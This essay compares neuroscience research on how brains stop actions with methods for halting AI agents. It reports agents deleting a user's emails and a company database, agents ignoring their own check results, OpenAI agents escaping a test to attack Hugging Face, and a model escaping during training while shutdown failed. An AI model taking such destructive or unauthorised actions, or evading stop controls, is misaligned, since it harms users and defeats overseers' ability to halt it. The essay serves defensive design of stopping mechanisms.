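When a requirement was added, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Opus completed only 13% when it never received the addition, so it was clearly using the new information. When agents completed a task, they usually did so within about ten actions of the change, and allowing more actions helped little.

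These results don't show how often an agent failed because of the interruption. The tasks were difficult, and the comparison runs never received the full instructions, so some agents might have failed even if the user had asked for the right thing from the start. The models are also about a year old. Even so, ten actions can do harm if one of them is a deletion.

An agent may also have to stop because of something it has found out for itself. *DMAIC-Bench* gave 13 models pairs of decisions at the same point in an analysis. The data made it right to continue in one case and wrong in the other. On average, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

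For example, engineers use a capability index to describe how well a factory process stays within its specifications, but the index is meaningless if the process is unstable. When their own checks had shown that the process was unstable, agents still calculated the index in 216 of 234 attempts.

The agents often had the information they needed to stop. In 272 decisions where stopping was right, the agent had correctly calculated and reported the result that should have stopped it, but it stopped in only 71. In 174 of the other 201, according to the record, the agent ran the check before the forbidden analysis. It therefore had the result in time but didn't act on it, much like a person who hears the tone but doesn't turn it into a command to stop.

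*DMAIC-Bench* counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent later ignores it. Human experts who reviewed a sample of reports were more lenient. Among 32 reports where the agent had failed to stop, they found that 17 relied on the invalid result or recommended something it couldn't support, while 15 left it out or used an acceptable alternative. An agent can make a bad calculation harmless by leaving it out of the report, but it can't undo the deletion of a folder that way.

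Earlier tests showed that giving GPT-6-astra permission to stop made it stop more often, including when it should have continued. An instruction can also improve one agent's restraint but make another stop too often. Stating the rules about prerequisites raised a DeepSeek model's rate of correct stops from 19% to 44% with almost no loss of correct continuation, but lowered GPT-6-astra's rate of correct continuation by 42 percentage points.

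### Two accidents in 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox (Fortune, 2026). According to her own account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

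Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the accident to context compaction. When an agent's record becomes too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and in this case the shorter version left out the instruction to wait for confirmation. A rule in the harness that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would have survived the compaction.

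In April, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the company's cloud provider erased both the database and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the agent had a problem with a password or access key and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume. The access token it used was more powerful than the company had realised. The Verge warns that some of these details come from the agent's own account, which may be unreliable, and notes that the company eventually recovered the data.

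Yue had time to intervene because the agent was still working through her emails, and the sooner she stopped it, the more of them she saved. PocketOS had almost no chance to cancel anything. Nine seconds is barely enough for someone already watching to read the command and find the right button, and the agent had already sent the deletion as a single request.

### Halting the harness instead of asking the model

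A stop message is just more text for the model to read. To stop the agent, the message has to reach the model, and the model has to treat it as an order and put that order ahead of the instruction to finish the task. In the simple loop that most agents follow, the model doesn't run while a command is running, so it can't read the message until the command finishes.

The harness can stop an agent even if the model doesn't comply, because the harness controls whether the model is called again. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5. A small piece of code checked each tool result for a halt order and ended the loop when it found one. This worked in all 120 trials, and no agent took another action. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

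The perfect score is unsurprising, since the code cannot continue once it finds the order. The test mainly shows that the code worked with real models and never ended a run by mistake in 60 trials without an order. The code would not stop an agent running outside the harness, and anyone who could write the order into a tool result could interrupt the agent's work.

OpenAI has built a stopping system for all the research jobs that involve its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company published in November 2026, says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, it works in several steps:

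1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. They can alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

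This should take 35 seconds at most. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from a cache, a temporary store that speeds up the permission checks. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This matters because an automatic shutdown can fail. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model's escape within 15 minutes, but the shutdown system didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

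Each way of stopping an agent leaves something running:

| Way of stopping | What it depends on | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent a message | The model notices the order and obeys it | Everything, if the model ignores the order |
| Refuse the model's next request | The software that runs the model checks permissions | Commands that have already started |
| End the loop and kill the running command | The operator controls the computer running the harness | Requests that another computer has already accepted |
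| Cancel the agent's passwords and tokens | Every service checks them again before acting | Operations that a service has already authorised |

Once the agent had sent the PocketOS deletion request, only the last computer in the chain could have stopped it. The cloud provider would have needed a way to cancel the request or keep the data recoverable for a while after deletion.

Stopping is harder still when many agents are involved. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. It describes how, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until someone traces an attack to the agents behind it, nobody can use it to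 decide which job to halt.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. Of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, about 80% had no stop at all. Incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while economic and social harms mostly lacked the legal authority. The 80% probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems, because reports of harm leave out most of the dangers that someone stopped in time.

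### Counting failures by cause

As in stopping research, developers should count unnoticed stop orders separately from late ones. They also need a third category for orders that an agent notices but doesn't follow. Researchers can't easily tell these from unnoticed orders by people's behaviour in a stop-signal task, but developers often can by reading an agent's written record. The record isn't perfect evidence, since an agent might notice an order and never mention it.

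Developers could also copy the task's design by sending the halt order at different moments and recording how often it works. If an agent fails even when the order comes very early, speed isn't the problem. They would have to repeat the test each time they replace the model, because the agent's behaviour can change.

The distinction already matters for OpenAI, whose monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert takes that long and someone orders a stop immediately, noticing accounts for 98% of the total time and Control Room for 2%. Halving the time to notice would therefore save far more time than making Control Room instantaneous, and would nearly halve the total.

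### Holding actions that can't be undone

A person who expects to have to stop can at best move more slowly, as participants in a stop-signal task do when they expect a tone. An AI agent's harness can instead hold the command, which avoids the race between going and stopping. The lesson of delaying a risky action therefore *carries over with a change*.

Engineers were already delaying risky actions, for example in email programs that wait a few seconds before sending a message. The race model adds a way to calculate how long the delay must be. Let N be the time it takes to notice the danger, S the time for a stop to take effect, A the time the action needs to do irreversible harm, and H the time the harness holds it first. The stop comes in time if:

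N + S < H + A

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. If the stopping system needs 35 seconds, the harness would have to hold such a command for more than 26 seconds, even if someone noticed the danger immediately. If noticing took 30 minutes, the harness would have to hold the command for more than 30 minutes and 26 seconds. Holding every command that long would make the agent useless, so the harness should hold only actions that it can't undo and let the agent work on something else in the meantime.

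A hold that ends automatically is still vulnerable to trigger failures. If the check misses the danger or never runs, the deletion goes ahead when the hold ends, however long it lasted. For irreversible actions, the harness should wait for explicit approval and treat no response as a refusal. This doesn't help if the approver says yes without reading, as Claude Code's users often seem to have done, but it does prevent the deletion from going ahead because a check never started.

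## Pausing everything, then cancelling selectively

The race model treats stopping as a single process, but many neuroscientists now think it has two stages. On this view, any sudden event briefly pauses all movement, and a slower process then cancels the action, changes it or lets it continue. If a door slams while the woman is reaching for her tea, her hand may hesitate and then carry on, but if she sees steam, it hesitates in the same way and then stops. Schmidt and Berke (2017) proposed the idea in *A Pause-then-Cancel model of stopping*, after recording from the basal ganglia of rats.

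### Fast and slow stop signals in rats

The rats did a version of the stop-signal task. Each rat held its nose in a central port until a high or low tone signalled it to move to the left or right port. On 30% of trials, a burst of white noise followed the tone, and the rat had to stay where it was to earn a sugar pellet.

Rats stop more easily when they are slow to start moving. The researchers therefore compared successful stops with slow responses on ordinary trials, and failed stops with fast responses. Any remaining difference just after the noise should come from the attempt to stop.

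| Cells | Time after the noise | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Subthalamic nucleus | Response peaks at about 15 ms | Successful and failed stops |
| Substantia nigra pars reticulata (an output nucleus) | Response peaks at about 35 ms | Successful stops only |
| External globus pallidus | Response begins at about 60–80 ms | After the noise but not after the go tone |
| Striatal cells preparing the movement | Activity drops at about 150 ms | Successful stops only |

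The first two rows suggest that the race between going and stopping takes place in the output nucleus, where the subthalamic signal and the direct pathway's inhibition converge. If the inhibition arrives first, the subthalamic signal can no longer make the output cells fire, and the rat moves.

But the subthalamic signal is too brief to stop a movement by itself. Many cells fire only a single spike, and simulations suggested that a longer signal would be needed to resist the direct pathway. The same cells also respond to the go tone, which would be odd if they cancelled movements. Schmidt and Berke concluded that the cells only delay movements. In human experiments they cite, people who received a "continue" signal instead of a stop signal still responded, but later than usual.

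A second group of cells, the arkypallidal cells of the external globus pallidus, seems to do the cancelling. They send inhibition back to the striatum and nowhere else. Mallet, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Arkypallidal Cells Send a Stop Signal to Striatum*, identified them in freely moving rats by their firing during sleep. In the task, these cells responded to the noise earlier and more strongly than other pallidal cells did, just before movement-related activity in the striatum collapsed. The pause would therefore block a movement at the output of the basal ganglia, while the arkypallidal cells would suppress the striatal activity driving it.

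This evidence is based on timing. In 2017, researchers had no way to briefly silence only the arkypallidal cells to see whether rats became worse at stopping. Yu and colleagues simulated a circuit that goes through the same two steps, with the subthalamic nucleus acting first. The example stop task in *CBGTPy* (2025), a simulation toolbox by Clapp, Bahuguna and colleagues, sends a subthalamic signal to every action and an arkypallidal signal to just one. Such simulations can show that the scheme would work, but researchers build in much of the wiring it depends on.

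### What a short pause gains

A pause helps because it gives a slow but accurate process time to finish. Let D be the stop-signal delay and G the go time, as in the race model. Let q be the time from the stop signal to the start of the pause, p the length of the pause, and C the time the cancel process takes. The person still makes the movement if it beats the pause, or if the pause ends before the cancel process has finished:

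G < D + q, or G + p < D + C

Suppose the stop signal comes after 200 milliseconds and the cancel process takes 250. Without a pause, every movement with a go time below 450 milliseconds happens before it can be cancelled. Now add a 100-millisecond pause that begins 150 milliseconds after the signal, roughly the delay that *Common and unique neurophysiological signatures for the stopping and revising of actions* reports for people. Only movements with a go time below 350 milliseconds now happen before they can be cancelled. For a person whose go times average 487 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, the failure rate falls from 36% to 9%. If the signal turns out to be harmless, the pause has delayed the movement by 100 milliseconds.

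The ordinary race model could mislead researchers in this example. It would put the person's stop-signal reaction time at 150 milliseconds, when the pause begins. A researcher might then dismiss brain activity at 250 milliseconds as too late to matter, even though the movement would go ahead without that activity. Schmidt and Berke warn against this mistake.

### One pause for every surprise

The rats' fastest signal probably comes from the brainstem. Even the part of the cortex that first receives sound takes about 12 milliseconds to respond to noise, so the frontal cortex has almost no time to contribute to a subthalamic response at 15 milliseconds. Diesburg and Wessel (2021), in *The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping*, give the cortex a larger role in people. In their model, the inferior frontal cortex triggers the pause through the hyperdirect pathway, and the indirect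 pathway carries out the slower cancellation. They also argue that noticing a sudden event automatically suppresses movement, which would explain why researchers have struggled to separate attention from stopping.

*A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements* (Soh, Hervault and colleagues, 2026) tested how selectively people stop their movements. The 15 participants had Parkinson's disease and electrodes implanted in the subthalamic nucleus to treat it. The electrodes could also record brain activity, so the patients could do the task long after surgery, on their usual medication.

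On most trials, two white circles appeared and the patient pressed a button with each hand. Sometimes the circles then changed colour. If both turned gold, the patient had to stop both hands. If only one did, the patient had to stop the corresponding hand and continue with the other. If both turned blue, the patient had to ignore the change.

| Trial | Average response time |
|---|---|
| Both hands, no colour change | 673 ms |
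| One hand from the start, no colour change | 711 ms |
| Both hands, blue signal ignored | 809 ms |
| One hand continues after the other is told to stop | 955 ms |

Ignoring a harmless signal delayed the response by 136 milliseconds. Stopping one hand delayed the other by 282 milliseconds, although the patients were hardly slower when they used only one hand from the start. Global stops, which suppress all movement, therefore seem to delay actions that should continue.

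The recordings suggest why. After each of the three colour changes, activity linked to stopping rose quickly in the subthalamic nucleus, and muscle activity dipped. The subthalamic activity stayed above its resting level for more than a second if both hands had to stop, but if a hand had to continue, it fell and the muscles restarted. Scalp recordings didn't differ between the three changes until about 450 milliseconds after the colour changed.

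Here this circuit took part in stopping one hand while the other continued, although researchers have often treated it as a brake on all movement. Soh and colleagues interpret this result as support for two stages. But recordings from a single nucleus can't show whether two pathways are involved, and some of the slowing may be time spent working out what a colour meant. *Cortico-basal ganglia dynamics of global and selective response inhibition in humans* (Soh, Hervault and colleagues, January 2026) is an earlier version of the same study, with the same 15 patients and response times, so it doesn't count as a second finding.

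Some evidence also suggests that the two stages begin in different parts of the cortex. Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping*, measured blood oxygen through the skulls of 28 people during a similar task. The pre-supplementary motor area was more active when people stopped one hand than when they ignored a signal. The inferior frontal gyrus showed no such difference, which would be expected if it responds to anything surprising, but this is weak evidence that it responds equally in both cases.

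### Slowing down on hard choices

The subthalamic nucleus may also hold actions back when a choice is hard, even without a stop signal. In the selection model by Gurney and colleagues, every bid excites this nucleus, so two strong bids produce more inhibition than one. The neuroscientist Michael Frank proposed that the added inhibition gives a person more time to choose between nearly equal options.

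Frank and colleagues tested the idea in *Hold your horses* (2007). People with Parkinson's disease learned by trial and error how often different symbols were correct. A choice between symbols that had been correct 80% and 30% of the time is easy, while one between 80% and 70% is hard. People normally slow down on the hard choices, but patients receiving electrical stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus sped up on them.

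Dopamine medication did not have this effect, but it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes. One model of the basal ganglia had predicted both results, which supports the model more strongly than if it had been fitted to them afterwards. The experiment is also evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers could compare behaviour with the stimulation on and off. But stimulation disturbs the whole nucleus, so the result doesn't show that the hyperdirect pathway in particular is responsible.

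Later results are mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* reviews four studies with 65 patients in all, and only two of the studies found that stimulation made responses to high-conflict choices more impulsive. *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation*, a study of 20 patients, found that stimulation combined with medication made quick responses more impulsive but did not change how much evidence patients gathered before a slower decision.

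The effect also doesn't seem to extend to everyday self-control. According to *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, stimulation can worsen choices by cutting deliberation short, yet impulse control disorders become less common after the surgery. The subthalamic brake may matter for decisions that take about a second but have little to do with problems such as compulsive gambling.

### Evidence for a single stopping process

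In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025) agree that stopping involves a broad suppression of movement, but they argue that this suppression is enough without a second stage.

In recordings from 17 people pressing keys, the finger muscles went completely quiet before the end of the stop-signal reaction time, so a separate cancel process would come too late to have quieted them. Another 20 people moved a computer mouse with their whole arm while researchers sent magnetic pulses into the motor cortex to make a muscle in the other hand twitch. A smaller twitch in that uninvolved muscle is a sign of global suppression. The suppression outlasted the arm muscle's activity when people stopped before moving, but when the arm was already moving, it ended in time for the opposing muscle to act as a brake.

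Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out that nobody has seen the rats' 15-millisecond signal in people or monkeys. In *A selective role for ventromedial subthalamic nucleus in inhibitory control*, 63 of 167 subthalamic cells in monkeys changed their firing during stopping. The changes came on average only 55 milliseconds before the end of the stop-signal reaction time, so they look more like part of a single stopping process than an early pause.

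Weber and colleagues conclude that most muscle recordings suggest one mechanism. Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024), who have developed the two-stage account, partly agree. They write in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* that few if any signs of a separate cancel process had been identified in the motor system.

However, a muscle goes quiet whether the brain has cancelled a command or only blocked it. Soh and colleagues found that muscle activity stayed above its resting level well after the first dip, even when both hands had to stop. They suggest that stopping must "keep winning", or the movement could still break out late. So the disagreement is partly about whether a command is still active upstream once the muscles are quiet. Ending the suppression early would test this, because a command that was only blocked should then produce the movement.

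Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. Isherwood, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study fMRI outlooks on subcortical BOLD responses in the stop-signal paradigm*, reanalysed raw scans of 174 people from five studies. They found no good evidence that successful stops activate the indirect or hyperdirect pathway more than ordinary responses do. Failed stops clearly activated the subthalamic nucleus. In one analysis, it was also more active in failed stops than in successful ones, but a stricter analysis gave only weak evidence of that difference.

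This activity may partly be a response to errors, since the nucleus responds to them and people usually realise at once that they have failed to stop. The result therefore may not conflict with the idea that subthalamic activity stops movements, although it seems to. The scanners took one image every 1.4 to 3 seconds, too slowly to separate an early pause from a reaction to a mistake. The nucleus is also small, and in the coarser scans it filled only about three or four of the small blocks that make up an image. Isherwood and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence against the pathways.

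Other methods give different results. *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* combined 39 stop-signal studies and found subthalamic activity, though in areas so small that it may have come from neighbouring structures. Electrodes inside the brain record timing much more precisely. *Cortico-subcortical β burst dynamics underlying movement cancellation in humans* used them and found more bursts of subthalamic activity before successful stops than before failed ones.

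There is good evidence for an early, broad suppression of movement in people. A separate cancel stage is plausible, but the best evidence for it still comes from rats that had trained for months.

### Quick and slow stages in AI systems

Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code also runs a quick, cautious check before a slower one, but for a different reason. The woman's arm is already moving, so her brain needs the pause to give the slower process time to finish. The harness can hold a command for as long as the check takes, so the quick stage only saves computing power.

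Removing the quick stage would therefore have opposite effects in the two systems. In the brain, losing the pause would let more unwanted movements through. In Claude Code, the harness blocks a command only if both stages flag it, so sending every command straight to the second stage could catch more dangerous ones but not fewer. It would also require much more computing and block more harmless commands.

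The two systems also differ when the slower stage fails. The neural pause wears off, and the movement goes ahead if nothing has cancelled it. Claude Code's harness is safer because it denies the action if the classifier doesn't return a usable verdict.

He and Feng borrowed the idea of inhibition for a method that decides when a language model should think longer. A small model first gives a short answer to a maths problem, usually about five tokens long. A controller then examines the problem, the answer and signs of how confident the model was. It estimates the improvement Q that slower reasoning would bring and its cost C, and withholds the quick answer if:

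Q − λC ≥ τ

Here λ sets how much cost matters, and τ is a threshold chosen on separate problems. If the controller withholds the answer, a second model works through the problem at length, and its answer replaces the first.

He and Feng tested this on 5,000 problems. The controller sent 410 of them (8.2%) to the slow model, and the other methods in the table that used that model sent the same number.

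| How the 410 problems were chosen | Problems answered correctly | Slow answers that fixed a mistake | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen, quick answers only | 47.90% | – | 5 |
| At random | 46.76% | 13.4% | 518 |
| Lowest average confidence in the quick answer | 48.22% | 21.2% | 583 |
| Smallest lead of the top token over its closest rival | 47.84% | 11.5% | 715 |
| By the controller | 48.92% | 27.1% | 519 |

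The controller chose better than the other methods, but the gain was small. The slow model fixed about 111 of the 410 answers, yet the total number of correct answers rose by only 51, so it must have spoiled about 60 that were already right. Sending it problems at random lowered accuracy, so slower reasoning helped only when the controller picked suitable problems. The method also used about 100 times as many tokens. Quick answers alone did slightly better on He and Feng's combined score for accuracy and cost, with 0.4789 against 0.4731.

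This is useful evidence that a slower second stage isn't necessarily more accurate, but it is less informative about vetting actions. A wrong answer to a maths problem does no damage by itself, and the controller was trained to predict when more thinking would help rather than to predict danger.

### Pausing agents that are already running

For commands that haven't started, the lesson of an early pause that takes little compute is *metaphor only*. The harness already holds these commands by default, and engineers were using cheap models to avoid running expensive ones before He and Feng compared this practice to inhibition.

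Once a command is running, time matters again and the lesson *carries over with a change*. Operating systems can suspend many running programs and resume them later, so a harness could suspend a deletion on weak suspicion and kill it only on strong evidence. Suppose a deletion destroys 100 files a second and a careful check takes 10 seconds. Suspending the deletion during the check saves 1,000 files if the alarm is real and delays the deletion by 10 seconds if it is false. Even if only one alarm in 100 is real, the 99 false ones add 16.5 minutes of waiting for every 1,000 files saved.

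OpenAI's monitoring can leave an agent running for up to 30 minutes while staff investigate an alert. Pausing the agent first would prevent further damage during that time but cause more interruptions. Unlike the brain's pause, this one should last until a person or system has reached a decision.

### Side effects of stopping everything

If one of the four subagents in the shared cloud account begins deleting the customer database, halting all four also interrupts the backup, much as the continuing hand was delayed in Soh and colleagues' study. The interrupted backup may be unusable. Software can usually avoid this by using a job's identification number to stop only that job. But it may take time to find out which job is responsible. OpenAI needed four days to trace an attack to its own agents. Until the responsible job is known, it is reasonable to pause every suspect job, then resume those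 that weren't responsible.

The lesson about global stops *carries over with a change*, because a suspended job can fail in ways that a delayed hand doesn't. Its connection may time out, or it may hold a lock on a file that another job needs. Developers could use the experiment's design to measure these effects. Along with real stop orders, they could send harmless alarms and orders that apply to only one subagent, then record how long the other jobs take to recover and whether they finish correctly.

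### Slowing down when proposals conflict

Conflict between actions is a poor guide to danger. When the four subagents submitted their bids, the bid for deleting the database was 0.9 and the next highest was 0.6, for the backup. A system that slowed down only when bids were close would have let the deletion through quickly. It might have hesitated between the backup and the restart, which had a bid of 0.5, although both are permissible.

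Results from He and Feng give another reason for doubt. Their method closest to Frank's idea looked for a narrow lead between rival tokens, and it did slightly worse than never using the slow model. The test used only two small models on mathematics, so it doesn't rule out better measures of conflict. Extra time can also help an agent choose between two good plans, but that is planning rather than vetting. As a way of deciding which actions to vet more carefully, slowing down on conflict is *metaphor only*. The harness should decide how carefully to check an action based on how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo it, even when there is no conflict between the agent's options.

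## The prefrontal cortex: overseer, detector or part of a network

Deciding how much harm an action could do takes judgement. Many people associate judgement with the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, whose cells hold a person's rules, goals and plans. Some designers of AI agents have named modules after it. Neuroscientists looking for a part of this region that oversees actions have concentrated on the right inferior frontal gyrus. Some think it works as a brake. Others think it detects important signals, whether or not those signals call for stopping. Others think control comes from whole networks and that no part of the brain is dedicated to inhibition.

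### A brake on the right side of the brain

The brake theory comes from the psychologists Adam Aron, Trevor Robbins and Russell Poldrack. In 2003, Aron and others found that damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) lengthened people's stop-signal reaction times, while damage to the left frontal lobe did not. In 2004, the three psychologists wrote that inhibition "is localized to right IFG alone". Their later version of the theory, in *Inhibition and the right inferior frontal cortex* (Aron, Robbins and Poldrack, 2014), describes a brake that outside signals or a person's own goals can turn on, fully or partly. In *Right inferior frontal cortex*, a reply to their critics the same year, they explained that "alone" had meant alone among prefrontal regions. They think the region acts through circuits that include the basal ganglia.

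Experiments on healthy people support the theory. In *Executive "brake failure" following deactivation of human frontal lobe*, Chambers, Bellgrove and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to briefly disrupt part of the right inferior frontal gyrus. This selectively impaired people's ability to stop an action they had already started.

Aron and colleagues also cite a study in which patients had to respond to every digit except 3. Of the six patients whose damage overlapped with the region, four responded to at least 60% of the 3s. Two of these patients still failed to hold back when retested years later, but they had no trouble when the task was reversed and they had to respond to the rare digit. They could evidently notice the digit, so their difficulty seemed to be with stopping. This is direct evidence against the detector theory, but it comes from only two people.

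The left side may matter as well. In *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008) gave 12 people with damage to that region a go/no-go task. Swick and Chatham (2014) report in *Ten years of inhibition revisited* that the damage impaired performance most when no-go signals were rare and holding back was hardest. Aron and colleagues reply that these patients may have had trouble keeping the rule in mind under time pressure.

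### A detector of important signals

In a stop-signal task, people have to notice the signal before they can stop, so a brain scan may show activity from either process. Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010) separated the two in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus* by changing the instructions but not the display. In each of three blocks, 14 people watched 262 arrows pointing left or right, and an upward arrow followed 68 of them. In the first block, they silently counted the upward arrows. In the second, they pressed a button only when an upward arrow appeared. In the third, they responded to every left or right arrow unless an upward arrow followed.

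Stopping was by far the hardest of the three tasks. Participants failed to hold back about 14 times on average, but made only one or two errors when counting or responding. The region was active in all three blocks. It was no more active when people stopped than when they responded, and somewhat less active when they only counted. If it were dedicated to stopping, it should have been most active in the third block, when people had to stop.

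The brake theory can accommodate this result if any important signal turns on the brake, even when the task doesn't call for stopping. In another experiment, people had to repeat their response after a signal, and the region was active even on trials where they didn't slow down. Aron and colleagues use this argument to suggest that the brake may have come on without slowing the response. Swick and Chatham object that such a theory may be impossible to disprove, because activity would support it whether or not people stopped.

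Aron and colleagues proposed a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would disrupt the region and see whether people could still stop but had trouble with something else, such as noticing signals. Brain scans can't test this because they don't disrupt the region.

### Sixteen patients with damage to the region

Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2003 study with better methods in *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation of inhibitory control*. They tested 16 people with damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, 16 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 32 healthy people matched for age and sex. Most of the damage came from strokes or surgery, often many years earlier.

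Each participant did 480 trials of a stop-signal task, and a tone signalled them to stop on a third of the trials. Choo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate trigger failures separately from stopping speed. They also used scalp electrodes to record beta bursts, which are brief episodes of rhythmic electrical activity. These bursts normally become more common over the frontal cortex soon after a stop signal, and then over the areas that control movement.

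| Group | Trigger failures | Stop time, standard method | Stop time, allowing for trigger failures | Extra frontal bursts on successful stops (normalised rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus | 16% | 307 ms | 268 ms | −0.005 |
| Healthy people matched to that group | 3% | 231 ms | 232 ms | 0.126 |
| Damage elsewhere | 2% | 255 ms | 244 ms | 0.092 |
| Healthy people matched to that group | 4% | 238 ms | 225 ms | 0.064 |

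At a rate of 16%, the patients' stopping process never started on about 26 of 160 stop trials, compared with about 5 for the healthy group. By the standard method, the patients were 76 milliseconds slower to stop than the healthy group. The model reduces this gap to about 35 milliseconds, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The standard method had therefore made failures to start the stopping process look like slow stopping.

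In patients who did stop more slowly, the whole range of stop times shifted toward slower times, without a clear increase in very slow stops. Choo and colleagues take this to mean that these patients were slower to register the tone, but they are interpreting the model's estimates and did not measure this directly.

The electrical recordings also suggest that the patients had trouble starting the stopping process. They had no extra frontal bursts when they stopped successfully. But when a frontal burst did occur, bursts over the movement areas followed as they did in healthy people. Choo and colleagues conclude that the region triggers stopping and other parts of the brain, probably the basal ganglia, carry it out.

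The evidence that the patients carried out stops normally is weaker than the evidence that they were impaired in starting them. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Some of the patients' frontal bursts may also have been background activity unrelated to the tone, since the bursts were no more common on successful stops than on ordinary trials. The damage usually extended beyond the region, often into the neighbouring insula, though Choo and colleagues argue that the insula becomes active too late to explain the results.

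These findings are evidence against the idea that the region applies the brake itself, but they don't meet Aron and colleagues' test, because the damage did impair stopping. The region could specifically trigger stopping, or it could detect any important event. Choo and colleagues point out that both may be partly true, since sudden events automatically suppress movement.

### Newer attempts to separate noticing from stopping

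Sebastian and colleagues analysed brain scans and linked trigger failures to deeper parts of the same circuit. People with more trigger failures had less activity in the substantia nigra when they failed to stop, and less in the region of the subthalamic nucleus when they succeeded. The researchers suggest that these people may be less reliable at working out that a signal matters.

The 2026 experiment by Kemp and colleagues suggests that the pre-supplementary motor area is a better candidate for cancelling actions than the inferior frontal gyrus, since only the former responded differently to stop signals and signals to ignore. But the difference was small compared with the variation between trials, and the left inferior frontal gyrus nearly showed a difference too. Both newer studies show associations, so unlike studies of brain damage or stimulation, they can't establish that a region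 causes people to stop.

### Control without a dedicated inhibitor

Other researchers doubt that the brain has a separate part for stopping. Hampshire (2015), in *Putting the brakes on inhibitory models of frontal lobe function*, analysed scans from several attention and stopping tasks and found no inhibitory module in the right inferior frontal cortex. Stopping used several networks that overlap there, and other tasks used these networks in different combinations. Hampshire and Sharp (2015), in *Contrasting network and modular perspectives on inhibitory control*, describe inhibition as the result of "biased local competition".

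*Large-scale functional neural network correlates of response inhibition*, a review of imaging studies, explains how this could work. Throughout the cortex, neighbouring groups of cells inhibit each other. Networks in the frontal and parietal lobes can strengthen one group, which then suppresses the others. The sight of steam could strengthen the woman's cells for keeping her hand back until they suppress those for reaching. Her arm would stop without any specialised part of her brain sending a stop signal.

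Later studies also find that stopping involves many areas. *Effective connectivity analysis of response inhibition functional network* (Di Giuliano, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports four networks active when 19 people correctly held back a response. For *Neuroanatomical Changes in the Stopping Network Across the Adult Lifespan* (2025), Kemp, Bazin and colleagues scanned 49 adults aged 21 to 83. They found clearer signs of ageing in the connections between stopping regions than in the regions themselves, which might help explain why older people stop more slowly.

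Many regions can take part in a task without being equally important to it. In Choo and colleagues' study, damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus greatly increased trigger failures, while damage elsewhere did not, which is hard to explain if control is spread evenly over the brain. But the other patients' damage was scattered across many regions, so the study can't rule out that another single region matters just as much. Aron and colleagues also accept that the right inferior frontal gyrus works as part of a network, but they disagree with Hampshire about whether any part of that network is specialised for stopping.

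### The homunculus problem

In all these experiments, the researchers tell participants what the signal means, whereas the woman has to understand for herself that steam means the tea is hot. None of the experiments requires the brain to work out whether an action is wise, which an overseer would have to do.

Placing a supervisor in the prefrontal cortex wouldn't explain how a person judges actions, because the supervisor would need the same understanding as the person. A theory can avoid this homunculus problem (from the Latin for "little man") only by explaining judgement in terms of parts that lack it.

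Learned gating is one way to do this. *Cognitive Control* gives the example of a phone that buzzes while someone is driving. Cells in the prefrontal cortex hold the fact that the person is driving. One loop through the basal ganglia controls when this fact can influence behaviour, and another controls which movement goes ahead. When the phone buzzes, the first loop lets the fact through, which makes the second loop more likely to release the movement that presses the mute button. Dopamine trains both loops according to how similar situations have turned out, so neither requires an understanding of driving. Simulated networks built this way have learned such rules and reused them in new tasks. But they learn what to release from rewards, so the quality of their decisions depends on how good those rewards are.

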